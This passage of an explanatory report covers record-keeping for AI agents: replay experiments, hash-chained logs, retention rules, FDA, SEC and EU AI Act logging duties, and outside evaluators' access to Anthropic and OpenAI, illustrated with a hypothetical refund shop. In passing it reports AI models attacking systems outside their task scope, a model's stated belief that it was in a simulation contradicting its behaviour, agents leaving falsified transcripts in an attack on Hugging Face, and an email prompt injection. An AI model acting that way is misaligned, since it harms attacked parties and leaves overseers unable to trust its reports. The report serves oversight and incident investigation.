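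The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests and training unrelated to cybersecurity. A first filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

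Searchers needed the full text of the transcripts to look for traces of internet access. Better labels would not have prevented the miss, because Anthropic believed that all these environments were sealed and would have recorded "none" for internet access in every case.

They also needed the text to still exist seven months later. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Under a 30-day limit, a January transcript would be deleted by early March. The refund shop should save its own logs, because its provider may no longer have them when the shop needs them.

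### Reconstruction and replay

Reconstruction means using records to work out which version of the agent handled a case, what it received, what it did and in what order. Replay means running the agent again on the same inputs to see the result. Unlike reconstruction, replay can also show what would have happened if something had been different, which is usually what people want to know when they ask for the cause of an incident.

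With ordinary software, the same program and the same inputs normally give the same result. Gruber and Hilgert could not get OpenClaw to behave identically twice, although they fixed everything under their control. A request for a reminder sometimes led it to create a scheduled job and sometimes to edit a file of things that it checks regularly. They give three reasons:

- Chance enters the model's replies. A model calculates how likely each possible next word is, and the software then usually draws one at random. A small difference early in a reply can lead to a different tool call, and everything after that differs too.
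- The surrounding code may assemble a different text. A new note in memory is enough.
- Outside services change. On 4 March the courier's tracking may have listed a parcel as in transit, and today it lists the same parcel as delivered.

The shop can largely remove the last two causes by feeding the model the saved text and the recorded tool results. It should also do this because a replay connected to the real payment system would pay the customers again. But recorded results work only while the agent makes the same requests it made originally. If it asks for a second photo during the replay, the log contains no reply, and someone has to make one up or set the case aside.

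An agent can behave differently from run to run even with the same configuration and inputs, so one replay proves little. Suppose a shop's agent pays on the wrong parcel's receipt in 30% of runs. A single rerun would come out right 70% of the time, and the shop might conclude that the agent was not at fault. Ten reruns would all come out right less than 3% of the time. The shop could turn the randomness down to its lowest setting, but it would then be testing a different configuration from the one it deployed.

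Anthropic used replay to revise its account of its own incidents. In one of them, an internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that its target was real, which Anthropic took in July as a modestly hopeful sign. When researchers later restarted the model from points partway through the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. The good outcome may have been luck, and researchers could not have discovered this by reading the transcript alone, however carefully.

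Replay also cast doubt on the reasoning text. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic accepted that the model believed this. Researchers later gave fresh copies of the same model the tool results from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be probable signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly identified such signs in its reasoning at about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's statements alone. Reasoning text is much weaker evidence of why a model acted than of what it wrote before acting.

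Researchers could test possible causes directly by editing the transcript before the rerun. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before its next step, in 40% when it came three steps earlier, and in none without a reminder. This suggests that the model continued partly because of its own recent activity. Investigators could have found at most a hint of this cause in logs.

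These experiments have limits. Another Claude model invented the tool results in the longer reruns, and AI graders classified the outcomes. Each rerun also began partway through a transcript, so the model might have kept misbehaving only because the earlier part contained misbehaviour. The experiments also required the models themselves, and the team at OpenAI was hampered because it didn't have them.

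### Eight reruns or four

With replay, the refund shop could test all eight combinations of its three changes in March (Reeve's prompt line, the new extension and the new model). It has about 1,000 cases from 3 to 12 March, so testing every combination would take 8,000 runs and cost £400 at 5p each. Suppose the warehouse has since recorded which parcels arrived, so that software can mark the results. The figures below are invented and show wrong refunds per 1,000 cases.

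| Prompt and extension | Old model (A) | New model (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, old extension | 10 | 10 |
| New prompt, old extension | 11 | 19 |
| Old prompt, new extension | 9 | 11 |
| New prompt, new extension | 10 | 20 |

Differences of one or two are noise. The extension had no visible effect. Neither Reeve's line with the old model nor the new model with the old line did any harm, but Reeve's line and the new model together doubled the number of wrong refunds. The shop would attribute this to the new model interpreting her wording more loosely than the old one did.

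If the provider has retired model A, the shop loses the middle column and has four combinations left. In those four, the old prompt produces about 10 wrong refunds and the new one about 20, so Reeve's edit appears to be to blame. That conclusion is good enough for fixing the problem, since the shop can't return to model A and restoring the old line will work. But it blames Reeve unfairly, because the four combinations don't show that her line was harmless until somebody else changed the model.

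The old activity logs can partly fill the gap. The agent handled roughly 600 cases between Reeve's edit and the model switch. At the doubled rate, it would have made about 12 wrong refunds, and the shop would see six or fewer only about one time in twenty. If the logs contain six, her line probably did little harm at first. But customers' behavior may also have changed during those days, for example because they learned that the agent accepted receipts. Investigators relying on the logs would then wrongly suspect the model. Running the same cases through both models would have distinguished between the two explanations.

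The shop should therefore run the tests with the old model first, while the provider still offers it, and analyze the results later. If model A is gone and the shop did not save version 2.3 of the extension, only two of the four remaining combinations can be tested.

### The minimum records

How long to keep these records is a matter of judgement. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, extending it when someone needs to investigate, and choosing a longer period for agents that do riskier work such as handling money. The shop could keep the log of each refund for as long as anyone can dispute the payment, and stop all deletion as soon as somebody suspects an incident. Manifests and change records contain little about customers and take up almost no space, so the shop can keep them for the life of the agent.

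Some records should come from outside the agent, so that investigators can correct a falsified or incomplete transcript. Tamper-evident storage only reveals changes made to a record after the software has saved it. The payment system's ledger serves as the refund shop's outside record, as the message archive did for METR.

| Minimum record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Manifest number, stored with every case | Which version of the agent handled this case? |
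| Saved copy of every prompt, tool, extension, index and memory file in the manifest | What did that version contain, and can anyone run it again? |
| Change record for each difference between manifests | Who changed the agent, why, and what did they expect to happen? |
| Full text sent to the model at each request, including tool descriptions | What information did the model have, and which actions were open to it? |
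| Each reply from the model, with any reasoning text the provider returns | What did the agent decide, and what reason did it give? |
| Each tool call, with its details, result and errors | What did the agent do, and what came back? |
| Time of every action and every change, from one clock | What happened first, and was the change already live? |
| Name of the model that answered, its settings and its retirement date | Which model would a replay need, and until when is it available? |
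| Payment ledger, warehouse records and other evidence from outside the agent | Did the logged actions really happen, and are any missing from the log? |
| List of logs that the shop has deleted, lost or never collected | Could the missing records change the answer? |

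## Whether the records can be trusted, and who may see them

The record of Dana Reeve's edit includes the words "nobody reviewed this edit". By 12 March, wrong refunds have doubled, and that line is awkward for the support manager whose standing permission let her make the change alone. If the manager can edit the record to read "reviewed on 3 March", an investigator will find an approval that never took place. The people who keep an agent's records are often the people an incident could embarrass, so the records need some protection from them.

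### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes such edits detectable. It is a log in which software computes each entry's hash from the entry's content together with the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous entry's hash and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a row of zeros as the previous hash. The hashes below are made up and shortened.

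| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash | Own hash if someone edits entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: prompt version 15 goes live; nobody reviewed the edit | 0000 | 3f7b | c852 |
| 2 | 5 March: extension version 2.4 arrives | 3f7b | a1d4 | 0b9e |
| 3 | 9 March: model B answers for the first time | a1d4 | 66e0 | f317 |

If the manager changes the first entry to "manager reviewed the edit", a program that checks the log recomputes the hash and gets c852, which does not match the stored 3f7b. The manager could replace 3f7b with c852, but the second entry also contains 3f7b, so the two entries would no longer match. Correcting the second entry changes its own hash to 0b9e, which breaks its link with the third. The same happens at each later entry, so hiding one edit means changing every later hash in the log. With a sound hash function, nobody can in practice find a different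 wording that produces the original hash.

Ojewale and colleagues' Python library checks its log this way. Somebody still has to run the check, and a chain can reveal an edit but can't prevent one or restore the original text.

### What the chain misses

The manager can defeat the chain by rewriting all of it. If each case adds ten entries, the shop's log grows by 365,000 entries a year, and a laptop can recompute that many hashes in a few seconds. The new chain will pass every check, because the checks only compare the log with itself.

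Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If someone deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and the log appears to stop on 5 March. An event that nobody recorded also leaves no broken link. If Reeve had falsely written "reviewed" on 3 March, the chain would have protected that entry as well as it protects a true one.

Digital signatures help protect the log against rewriting. A signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If a separate machine signs each entry, the manager can recompute the hashes but can't sign the new versions. This fails if the key is on the same computer as the log, because anyone who controls that computer can sign anything. Replacing the key every hour and destroying the old one keeps an intruder who breaks in at noon from forging the morning's entries. Signatures alone don't show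 that entries have been removed from the end of the log, because the remaining entries are still properly signed.

The shop can detect both rewritten and missing entries by giving its latest hash to an outsider, such as its accountant, each night. The hash reveals nothing about the contents to the accountant. If no entry in the log later has that hash, somebody has rewritten the log or cut it short. The company Surety began publishing its hashes in *The New York Times* in 1995, which made them very hard to alter. If the shop sends a hash each night, someone still has up to a day to change the newest entries. Sending one every hour would shorten that to an hour.

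Neither method helps if the log was false from the start, as parts of some transcripts were in the attack on Hugging Face. The record should therefore come from a separate program that relays and copies every message between the agent and its model and tools. The agent must have no login that lets it write to that program's log. The network must also block every connection that bypasses the program, because an agent that can run its own code on a machine with open network access may find another route to a tool.

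The shop can also check its log against the tool providers' logs. Chan and colleagues point out that a deployer generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only those that involve its own service. The payment company can confirm refunds but not what the agent emailed to customers, so the shop needs an outside record for each important tool.

Suppose the shop's log lists 41 refunds for 4 March and the payment company lists 42. The extra refund was never logged and needs urgent investigation. A refund in the shop's log that the payment company never received may just be a failed request. The shop should match individual refunds by reference number, because one unlogged refund and one false entry would leave the totals equal.

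The nightly hash and the payment check are probably enough for a small shop, since both cost little and rely on someone outside the shop. A separate signing machine makes more sense for a bank, where more people can reach the logs and have more to gain from changing them.

### Audit trails in regulated industries

The FDA regulation 21 CFR Part 11 has set rules on electronic audit trails for drug and device companies in the United States since 1997. It applies when a company uses electronic records to satisfy other FDA rules, such as a factory's record of each batch of tablets. Software must automatically keep a secure, time-stamped trail of every operator action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change may not obscure what the record contained before. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let FDA inspectors read and copy it. A signed record must show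 the signer's name, the time of signing and what the signature means, such as authorship or approval.

Part 11 doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other technique, and its audit-trail clause doesn't require a reason for each change. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing that clause, though companies must still follow the record-keeping rules for their products.

If an agent corrected a batch record, its correction would belong in the trail just as an employee's would. An edit to the agent's prompt is harder to classify, because Part 11 requires a time-ordered trail of changes to "systems documentation", and a company could argue that a prompt is part of the system and not a document about it. The company would gain little from this argument, because Part 11 also requires companies to validate the systems that handle these records.

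For 25 years, SEC Rule 17a-4 required brokers that stored records electronically to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative. A broker may now use ordinary storage if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion, including who was responsible where that applies, and can recreate the original record from that trail.

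An agent's records suit a mixture of unalterable storage and audit trails. Nobody has a good reason to edit yesterday's activity log, so it can go into unalterable storage. Prompts change every few days, so an audit trail that preserves each old version is more practical for them. The shop can't delete a customer's data from unalterable storage before the lock expires, even if she asks and has a legal right to deletion, so the lock should last no longer than the shop needs the log.

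Under either option, the broker's system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately. The rule also requires a senior executive or an outside company to promise the regulators in advance that they will hand over the records if the broker doesn't.

The rule covers listed types of record, and prompts aren't on the list. The closest type may be the procedures manual. A broker must keep each version of its manual until three years after it stops using that version, and a prompt that tells an agent how to comply with the rules serves much the same purpose as a manual. But the rule describes manuals for supervising people, so a broker could reasonably dispute that a prompt counts as one.

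### The AI Act's logging articles

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must include events that help people monitor the system after release, monitor its operation at the deployer, and identify situations that may create a risk or lead to a substantial modification. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must show, among other things, when each use began and ended and who verified the result.

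Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. None of the three articles requires the logs to be tamper-evident, so a plain text file that an administrator can edit might well satisfy them.

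These articles are mainly about operation. Ojewale and colleagues describe Article 12 as a way for regulators to verify that a system operated in line with its intended purpose. The phrase about substantial modifications gives some basis for a wider reading, because nobody can identify a modification from a log that doesn't show which version was running. A careful provider would therefore record the manifest number with each event. But the article doesn't require a record of who changed a prompt or why.

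Separate provisions of the Act cover changes. A provider's quality management system must include procedures for managing modifications, and the technical documentation must describe relevant changes to the system over its life. The provider must keep that documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market, while the minimum for logs is six months.

Deployers have no equivalent duty. Suppose an employer uses a high-risk agent to rank job applicants, and a recruiter edits the prompt to give more weight to gaps in employment. The employer must keep six months of logs, which may show that some applicants' scores fell. Unless the logs include the full prompt, they may not show that anybody edited it. Without a record of the edit, an authority would struggle to find out whether it was a substantial modification that made the employer a provider.

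A technical standard may eventually make Article 12 more precise. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open for voting from November 2025 to February 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes its scope as common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, while a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, gives the international standard a 2026 date but still labels the European version a final draft.

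In October 2026 the European Commission announced the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is where the Act puts its procedures for modifications. Companies therefore have an official standard for managing changes under the Act before they have one for logging. They also have time to prepare, since the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

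### The case for deleting

An investigator would prefer the shop to keep every log forever, but the log of one refund can contain a customer's name, address, photographs and perhaps a complaint about a medical product. Data protection law in the EU and the UK lets a company keep such data only for as long as it needs them for a stated purpose, and often gives people a right to have them erased. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may choose not to store users' inputs, to protect their privacy.

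A complete log is also a security risk. It gathers in one place what the agent read from the order system, the payment system and its own memory, so it is a more attractive target for a thief than any one of them. It also contains any password that a tool has returned. A competitor who obtained the log would learn trade secrets, such as how the shop sets its refund limits or what it pays its suppliers.

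Storage cost is the weakest objection to keeping the records. At the refund agent's rate of 0.2 megabytes per case, a company handling a million cases a day would produce about 73 terabytes a year. At two cents per gigabyte a month, cloud storage would cost roughly $1,500 a month by the end of the first year. Compression would cut this considerably because each request repeats most of the previous one.

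The hardest conflict is with customers whose contracts bar the provider from storing prompts or replies once it has answered. Such a customer may be a hospital or law firm with a duty of confidentiality. After an incident, the provider can't help much, so an investigation depends mainly on what the deployer kept. The contract can still allow the provider to record the time, model version and settings of each request. These details contain little confidential information, and the deployer can't reliably find them out for itself.

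One compromise is to keep logs for a short time by default and suspend deletion after an incident. This works only if someone notices the incident before the logs are deleted. If people discovered half of the remaining hidden incidents each month, deleting logs after one month would lose the evidence for half of all incidents, while deleting them after six months would lose it for one in 64. Real delays are less regular, and the subtle faults for which logs are most needed probably take the longest to find. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum would have been too short for Anthropic's January incident, which came to light in August.

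Redaction lets the shop keep logs longer, but it can remove details an investigator needs. If the software had blacked out every parcel number, nobody could have discovered that the £38 refund relied on the wrong parcel's receipt. It would be better to replace each number with its own code, used wherever that number appears, so that an investigator can still see that the receipt and the order don't match. Photographs are harder to treat this way. A replay on redacted text may also give a different result because the model's input has changed.

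The shop could instead delete the content and keep only its hash. It could then confirm that the customer's photo of the receipt is the file the agent received, but only if she still has the original file, because even a resized copy won't match the hash.

A hash can also reveal the original content if that content has few possible values. A five-digit order number, for example, has only 100,000, and a computer can hash them all in under a second to find the match. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the content before hashing it. If the hash chain contains only salted hashes and the conversations are stored elsewhere, the shop can also delete a conversation and its salt without breaking any link.

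Keeping the configuration longer than the conversations is the most useful of these compromises. Once the conversations are deleted, the shop can't show what the agent told a particular customer, but it can rerun the old version on test cases to see how the agent tended to behave, as long as the model is available. The agent's memory is the main exception, because its notes about customers are personal data stored in the configuration. Change records also name employees such as Reeve, who have privacy rights too.

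A reasonable schedule for the shop might look like this.

| Record | Kept for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, manifests, change records and hash chain | Life of the agent and six years after | Most contract claims in England expire after six years |
| Payment ledger | Six years | Tax records |
| Full text of requests, replies and tool calls | Six months | Catches most late discoveries |
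| Customers' photos | 120 days, then a salted hash | Usual limit for disputing a card payment |
| Nightly copies of memory | Six months | Personal data, but needed to rerun a case |

The retention period for the full text is the hardest to settle. Six months seems a fair compromise for refunds averaging £38. Keeping the text for a year would help with more of the problems that are discovered late, and an agent that made medical or lending decisions would need a longer period still.

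### Who may look

The widest audience is the public, and the record companies most often publish is the system prompt. A series of dated prompts, such as the one Anthropic publishes for its Claude chat apps, lets outsiders notice changes the company didn't announce. But the system prompt is only one part of the configuration, and Anthropic's page doesn't include the prompts that businesses write for their own agents built on Claude.

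The refund shop has a good reason not to publish its prompt. A cheat who read that the agent accepts drop-off receipts for refunds up to £20 would know what to forge. The shop could instead publish a dated, salted hash of each new version. Customers would learn that the prompt changed on 3 March without learning how. If a dispute reached court, the shop could produce the wording and the salt to prove that it had committed to that version on that date.

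Regulators can see far more than the public. The FDA and the SEC can demand records from the companies they regulate, and under the AI Act a provider must give an authority access to its logs if the authority makes a reasoned request. After a serious incident, the Act also requires the provider to tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule is useful for agents because people naturally want to fix a bad prompt immediately. Saving the old version first lets a company fix the prompt and still preserve the evidence.

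Courts can override a company's deletion schedule, so a promise to delete data later is weaker than a promise never to store it. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and said the order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements. Its duty to preserve new data ended that September.

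US courts can also penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. Their rules of evidence let a qualified person certify, by comparing hashes, that a copy is identical to the original. The judge or jury must still decide whether the original log was accurate.

### Evaluators with standing access

Since October 2026 a few outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies with continuing access to internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine that material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

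EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees can use Anthropic's internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Under the terms, Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within those categories.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as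 well as its honesty.

Redaction had mattered much less a few months earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Redaction may have mattered more in the later assessment because that assessment dealt with how Anthropic does its research, which is what competitors would most like to know, and not because the company had become more secretive.

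A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full version of the November assessment. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter dated 4 December, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused, citing commercial sensitivity. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair replied the same day, in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to withhold it from a committee that will keep it confidential. That seems right in principle, though every extra reader makes a leak more likely.

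Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank can't send its examiners away. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and cites METR's disclosure that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are serious objections, but METR has published findings that Anthropic may not have welcomed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

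OpenAI's programme gives outsiders less access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access isn't comparable. Transluce has six weeks and takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides any request for more access, though Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

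OpenAI can request redactions to Transluce's report, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model, so under these terms the public would not see findings about a similar one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms, which let OpenAI request the redaction of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the group was saying that OpenAI had narrowed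 the pilot and that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching an answer.

The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for change records. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time.

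An evaluator who can read code, training data and monitoring records can establish much of what changed and when. The reasons for a change are often in a chat message or an engineer's memory, and OpenAI's terms restrict those sources most.

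## Whether a change record makes anyone answerable

The record of 3 March names Dana Reeve as the author of the line about drop-off receipts and gives her reason for it. But the record does not make her answerable if nobody reads it, or if its readers have no power to question her or act on her answers.

### Accountability and traceability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a manager, a regulator or a court. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* points out that these consequences can be good as well as bad. A manager who praises Reeve for an honest record is therefore also holding her to account.

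People also use "accountable" more loosely, as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a virtue, which people see in a well-run organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, which lets a forum call an actor to account. A company that keeps thorough records may have the virtue without being subject to any mechanism.

Traceability is a property of the system and its records. Kroll argues in *Outlining Traceability* (2021) that it requires people to establish how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains its behaviour. A version history cannot provide all of that. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes a stricter definition from a technical report on configuration management: the degree to which each element "establishes its reason for existing". The saved text of Reeve's line would not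 meet this definition, but her change record would, because it links the line to the courier's late tracking.

But the paper adds that such records do not settle what the definitions promise. Someone still has to decide whether late tracking was a good enough reason to accept weaker proof, and whether five trials were enough. A change record gives the forum facts and a first explanation, but the power to ask further questions and impose consequences has to come from elsewhere, such as an employment contract, a regulator or a court.

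### The argument for a legal duty

The argument for making change records compulsory has four premises:

1. Configuration changes cause a material share of agents' failures.
2. Without a record made at the time, investigators often can't identify the change responsible.
3. Once they have identified it, someone can be made to answer for it, or can correct the fault.
4. The cost of the records is proportionate.

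It also assumes that companies won't keep good enough records by choice. That assumption seems sound, at least for records of why a change was made. Only about one in fifteen of the commit messages that Tafreshipour and colleagues read gave any detail about the purpose of a prompt change.

### How many failures begin with a change

There is little evidence for the first premise. Kraishan and Bharti counted how often extensions change, and Tafreshipour's team did the same for prompts, but neither group measured what share of agents' failures came from changes. The main public databases of AI incidents can't supply that figure either, because their entries rarely include the versions and tools involved.

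The nearest figures come from other fields. Changes caused 79% of software recalls in the FDA's old analysis, but only 7.4% of customer-facing incidents and 24% of high-severity ones in the FCA's study. The share for agents could easily fall outside that range, since they change more often than medical devices such as pumps and fail in different ways.

Some agents fail when nobody has changed anything. Anthropic's test environments had internet access that nobody knew about, and the EchoLeak attack needed only a malicious email. An agent also makes ordinary mistakes at a steady rate. Although the refund shop's error rate doubled, the old agent would still have made about half as many wrong refunds as the new one on the same number of cases.

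Counting every failure that follows a change within a week as caused by that change would overstate the share of failures that changes cause, and make the premise look far stronger than it is. If people change an agent at random moments, on average once every three days, the chance of at least one change in any given week is 1 − e^(−7/3), or about 90%. So about nine in ten failures that have nothing to do with a change would still follow one within a week.

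The argument can still hold if changes cause only a fairly small share of failures. Records also let investigators rule changes out, which saves time when the cause is something else. And if agents resemble financial systems, the failures that changes cause may be the most serious.

### Finding the change without a record

The second premise is strongest for the parts of an agent that its deployer doesn't control. If the shop hadn't logged the name of the model that answered, it might never have learned that the model changed on 9 March. The premise is also strong when someone edits a prompt in a web form that overwrites the old text.

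The case for legally requiring a change record is much weaker for a prompt stored in Git, where an investigator can find the edit in minutes anyway. But finding the edit may not be enough to explain a fault. Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause of a Claude Code fault that it had introduced itself.

Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With an audit trail, the bank no longer has to piece together versions, settings and approvals from memory. They acknowledge that it still has to analyse logs and interview staff to learn why this customer got bad advice.

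To identify a change, investigators need the old version, the new version and the time of the switch, all of which software can save automatically. They don't need Reeve's reason, the effect she expected or her approver's name. Those entries take most of the human effort and matter mainly for judging whether she acted sensibly and whether it's safe to undo her change. A law meant only to help companies repair their agents could therefore require much less than a full change record.

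### From the change to the person

Repair and accountability also differ in the third premise. The shop can restore the old line on 12 March without deciding who was at fault, and it would be right to do so at once. But to hold somebody to account, it needs to know what caused the wrong refunds and who was responsible for that cause.

A record of changes in time order doesn't establish either. Reeve's edit came first, but the reruns showed that it did no visible harm until the provider switched the model. Lawyers often ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. Removing either Reeve's edit or the model switch would have prevented the doubling, so the test identifies both as causes but doesn't divide the blame between them.

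The political scientist Dennis Thompson called a related difficulty "the problem of many hands" in 1980. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. At the shop, at least five people or companies made a decision that bears on the refunds.

| Who | Decision | Who can question them | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Reeve | Accepted receipts after five trials | Her manager and the owner | Training, or a narrower permission |
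| Support manager | Let staff reword the prompt without review | The owner | Loss of the power to give standing permissions |
| Whoever chose the alias | Let the model change without a test | The owner | A fixed model version from now on |
| Extension's maker | Published version 2.4 | The shop, as a customer | Loss of the shop's business |
| Model provider | Switched the model behind the alias | The shop, with little hope of a full answer | Loss of the shop's business |

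Only the owner has real power to hold anyone to account, and only the shop's own staff. The extension's maker has nothing to answer for, because the reruns ruled out version 2.4 as the cause. The provider owes its customers notice and an honest description of the new model, but an alias exists to let it switch models. The owner should put the hardest questions to the support manager, whose standing permission let one person weaken a control on payments. The owner should also ask why nobody had questioned that permission since January.

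A careless owner would probably blame Reeve, because her name is on the most obvious change, while the entry for the model reads "the provider; probably no named person". A record that names only one person makes that person easy to blame, especially if she was the last to edit the prompt and openly wrote that nobody had reviewed her work. If the shop punishes her for admitting that, the next employee will leave it out of the record.

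Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit trails move the burden of accountability from outside watchdogs to developers and deployers, and that the existence of logs shouldn't legitimise surveillance of workers. They suggest future field experiments to test whether the availability of an audit trail changes anyone's behaviour.

### Costs and paper compliance

The refund shop can easily justify the cost of keeping change records. At ten minutes a record and £15 an hour, recording 120 edits a year costs £300. A doubled error rate costs the shop £38 a day, so the records cover their cost if they help the shop end one such problem a year eight days sooner.

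The calculation changes for a sole trader whose agent handles ten refunds a week. A doubled error rate would cost that trader about £200 a year, which is less than the cost of writing 120 records, so a duty that ignored size would cost the trader more than it could save. But size is a poor measure of risk, because a one-person company can sell an agent that gives dosing advice to thousands of patients. It makes more sense to base the duty on the harm an agent could do to other people. Even the sole trader should keep automatic copies of old prompts, because they cost almost nothing.

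The more worrying risk is that records look right but mean nothing. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits often examine an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself, and that organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. In Power's account, an organisation may keep the audit separate from its real work, so that the paperwork is in order but nothing else changes, or the audit may take over the work, so that people do whatever is easiest to document.

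Employees at the shop could type "improved clarity" into the reason field 120 times a year, and an inspector who checked only that the field was full would pass every record. They could also stop fixing small faults in the prompt because each fix means another form. AI makes empty paperwork even easier to produce, since a model can write a detailed and plausible reason for any edit in seconds. A well-written record is therefore much weaker evidence than it used to be that a person thought about the change.

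Power's argument is an objection to inspections that only check whether forms were completed. The owner can do better by picking five records a month, comparing each expected effect with what happened, and asking whoever wrote one of them to explain it in person. An employee who let a model invent the reason will struggle to answer. Bovens's definition requires this kind of questioning, and the whole review takes perhaps an hour.

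### Liability or monitoring instead

Critics of compulsory records can accept most of this and still prefer strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody proves that it was careless. The injured person then doesn't need to learn which employee edited what, and the company has a reason to choose whichever precautions prevent the most harm for the money. Those may be change records, a £50 cap on refunds or more testing, and the company is better placed than a regulator to know which.

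Regulators could also require companies to monitor what their agents do, whatever the cause. Suppose the shop handles 700 cases a week and raises an alarm if it finds 13 or more wrong refunds in a week. At the old rate it expects seven, and chance alone would trigger the alarm once or twice a year. At the doubled rate it expects 14, and the alarm would go off within two weeks about 87% of the time. The alarm would work equally well whether the errors came from a new model, a malicious extension or customers who had learned to cheat, none of which a change record detects.

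These are good reasons not to rely on records alone, but strict liability removes only the need to prove carelessness. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If someone edits the agent every three days, she has to show this for the version she used. A company that pays her may want to recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty part, which requires the same evidence. Liability also does little to deter a company that couldn't pay the damages.

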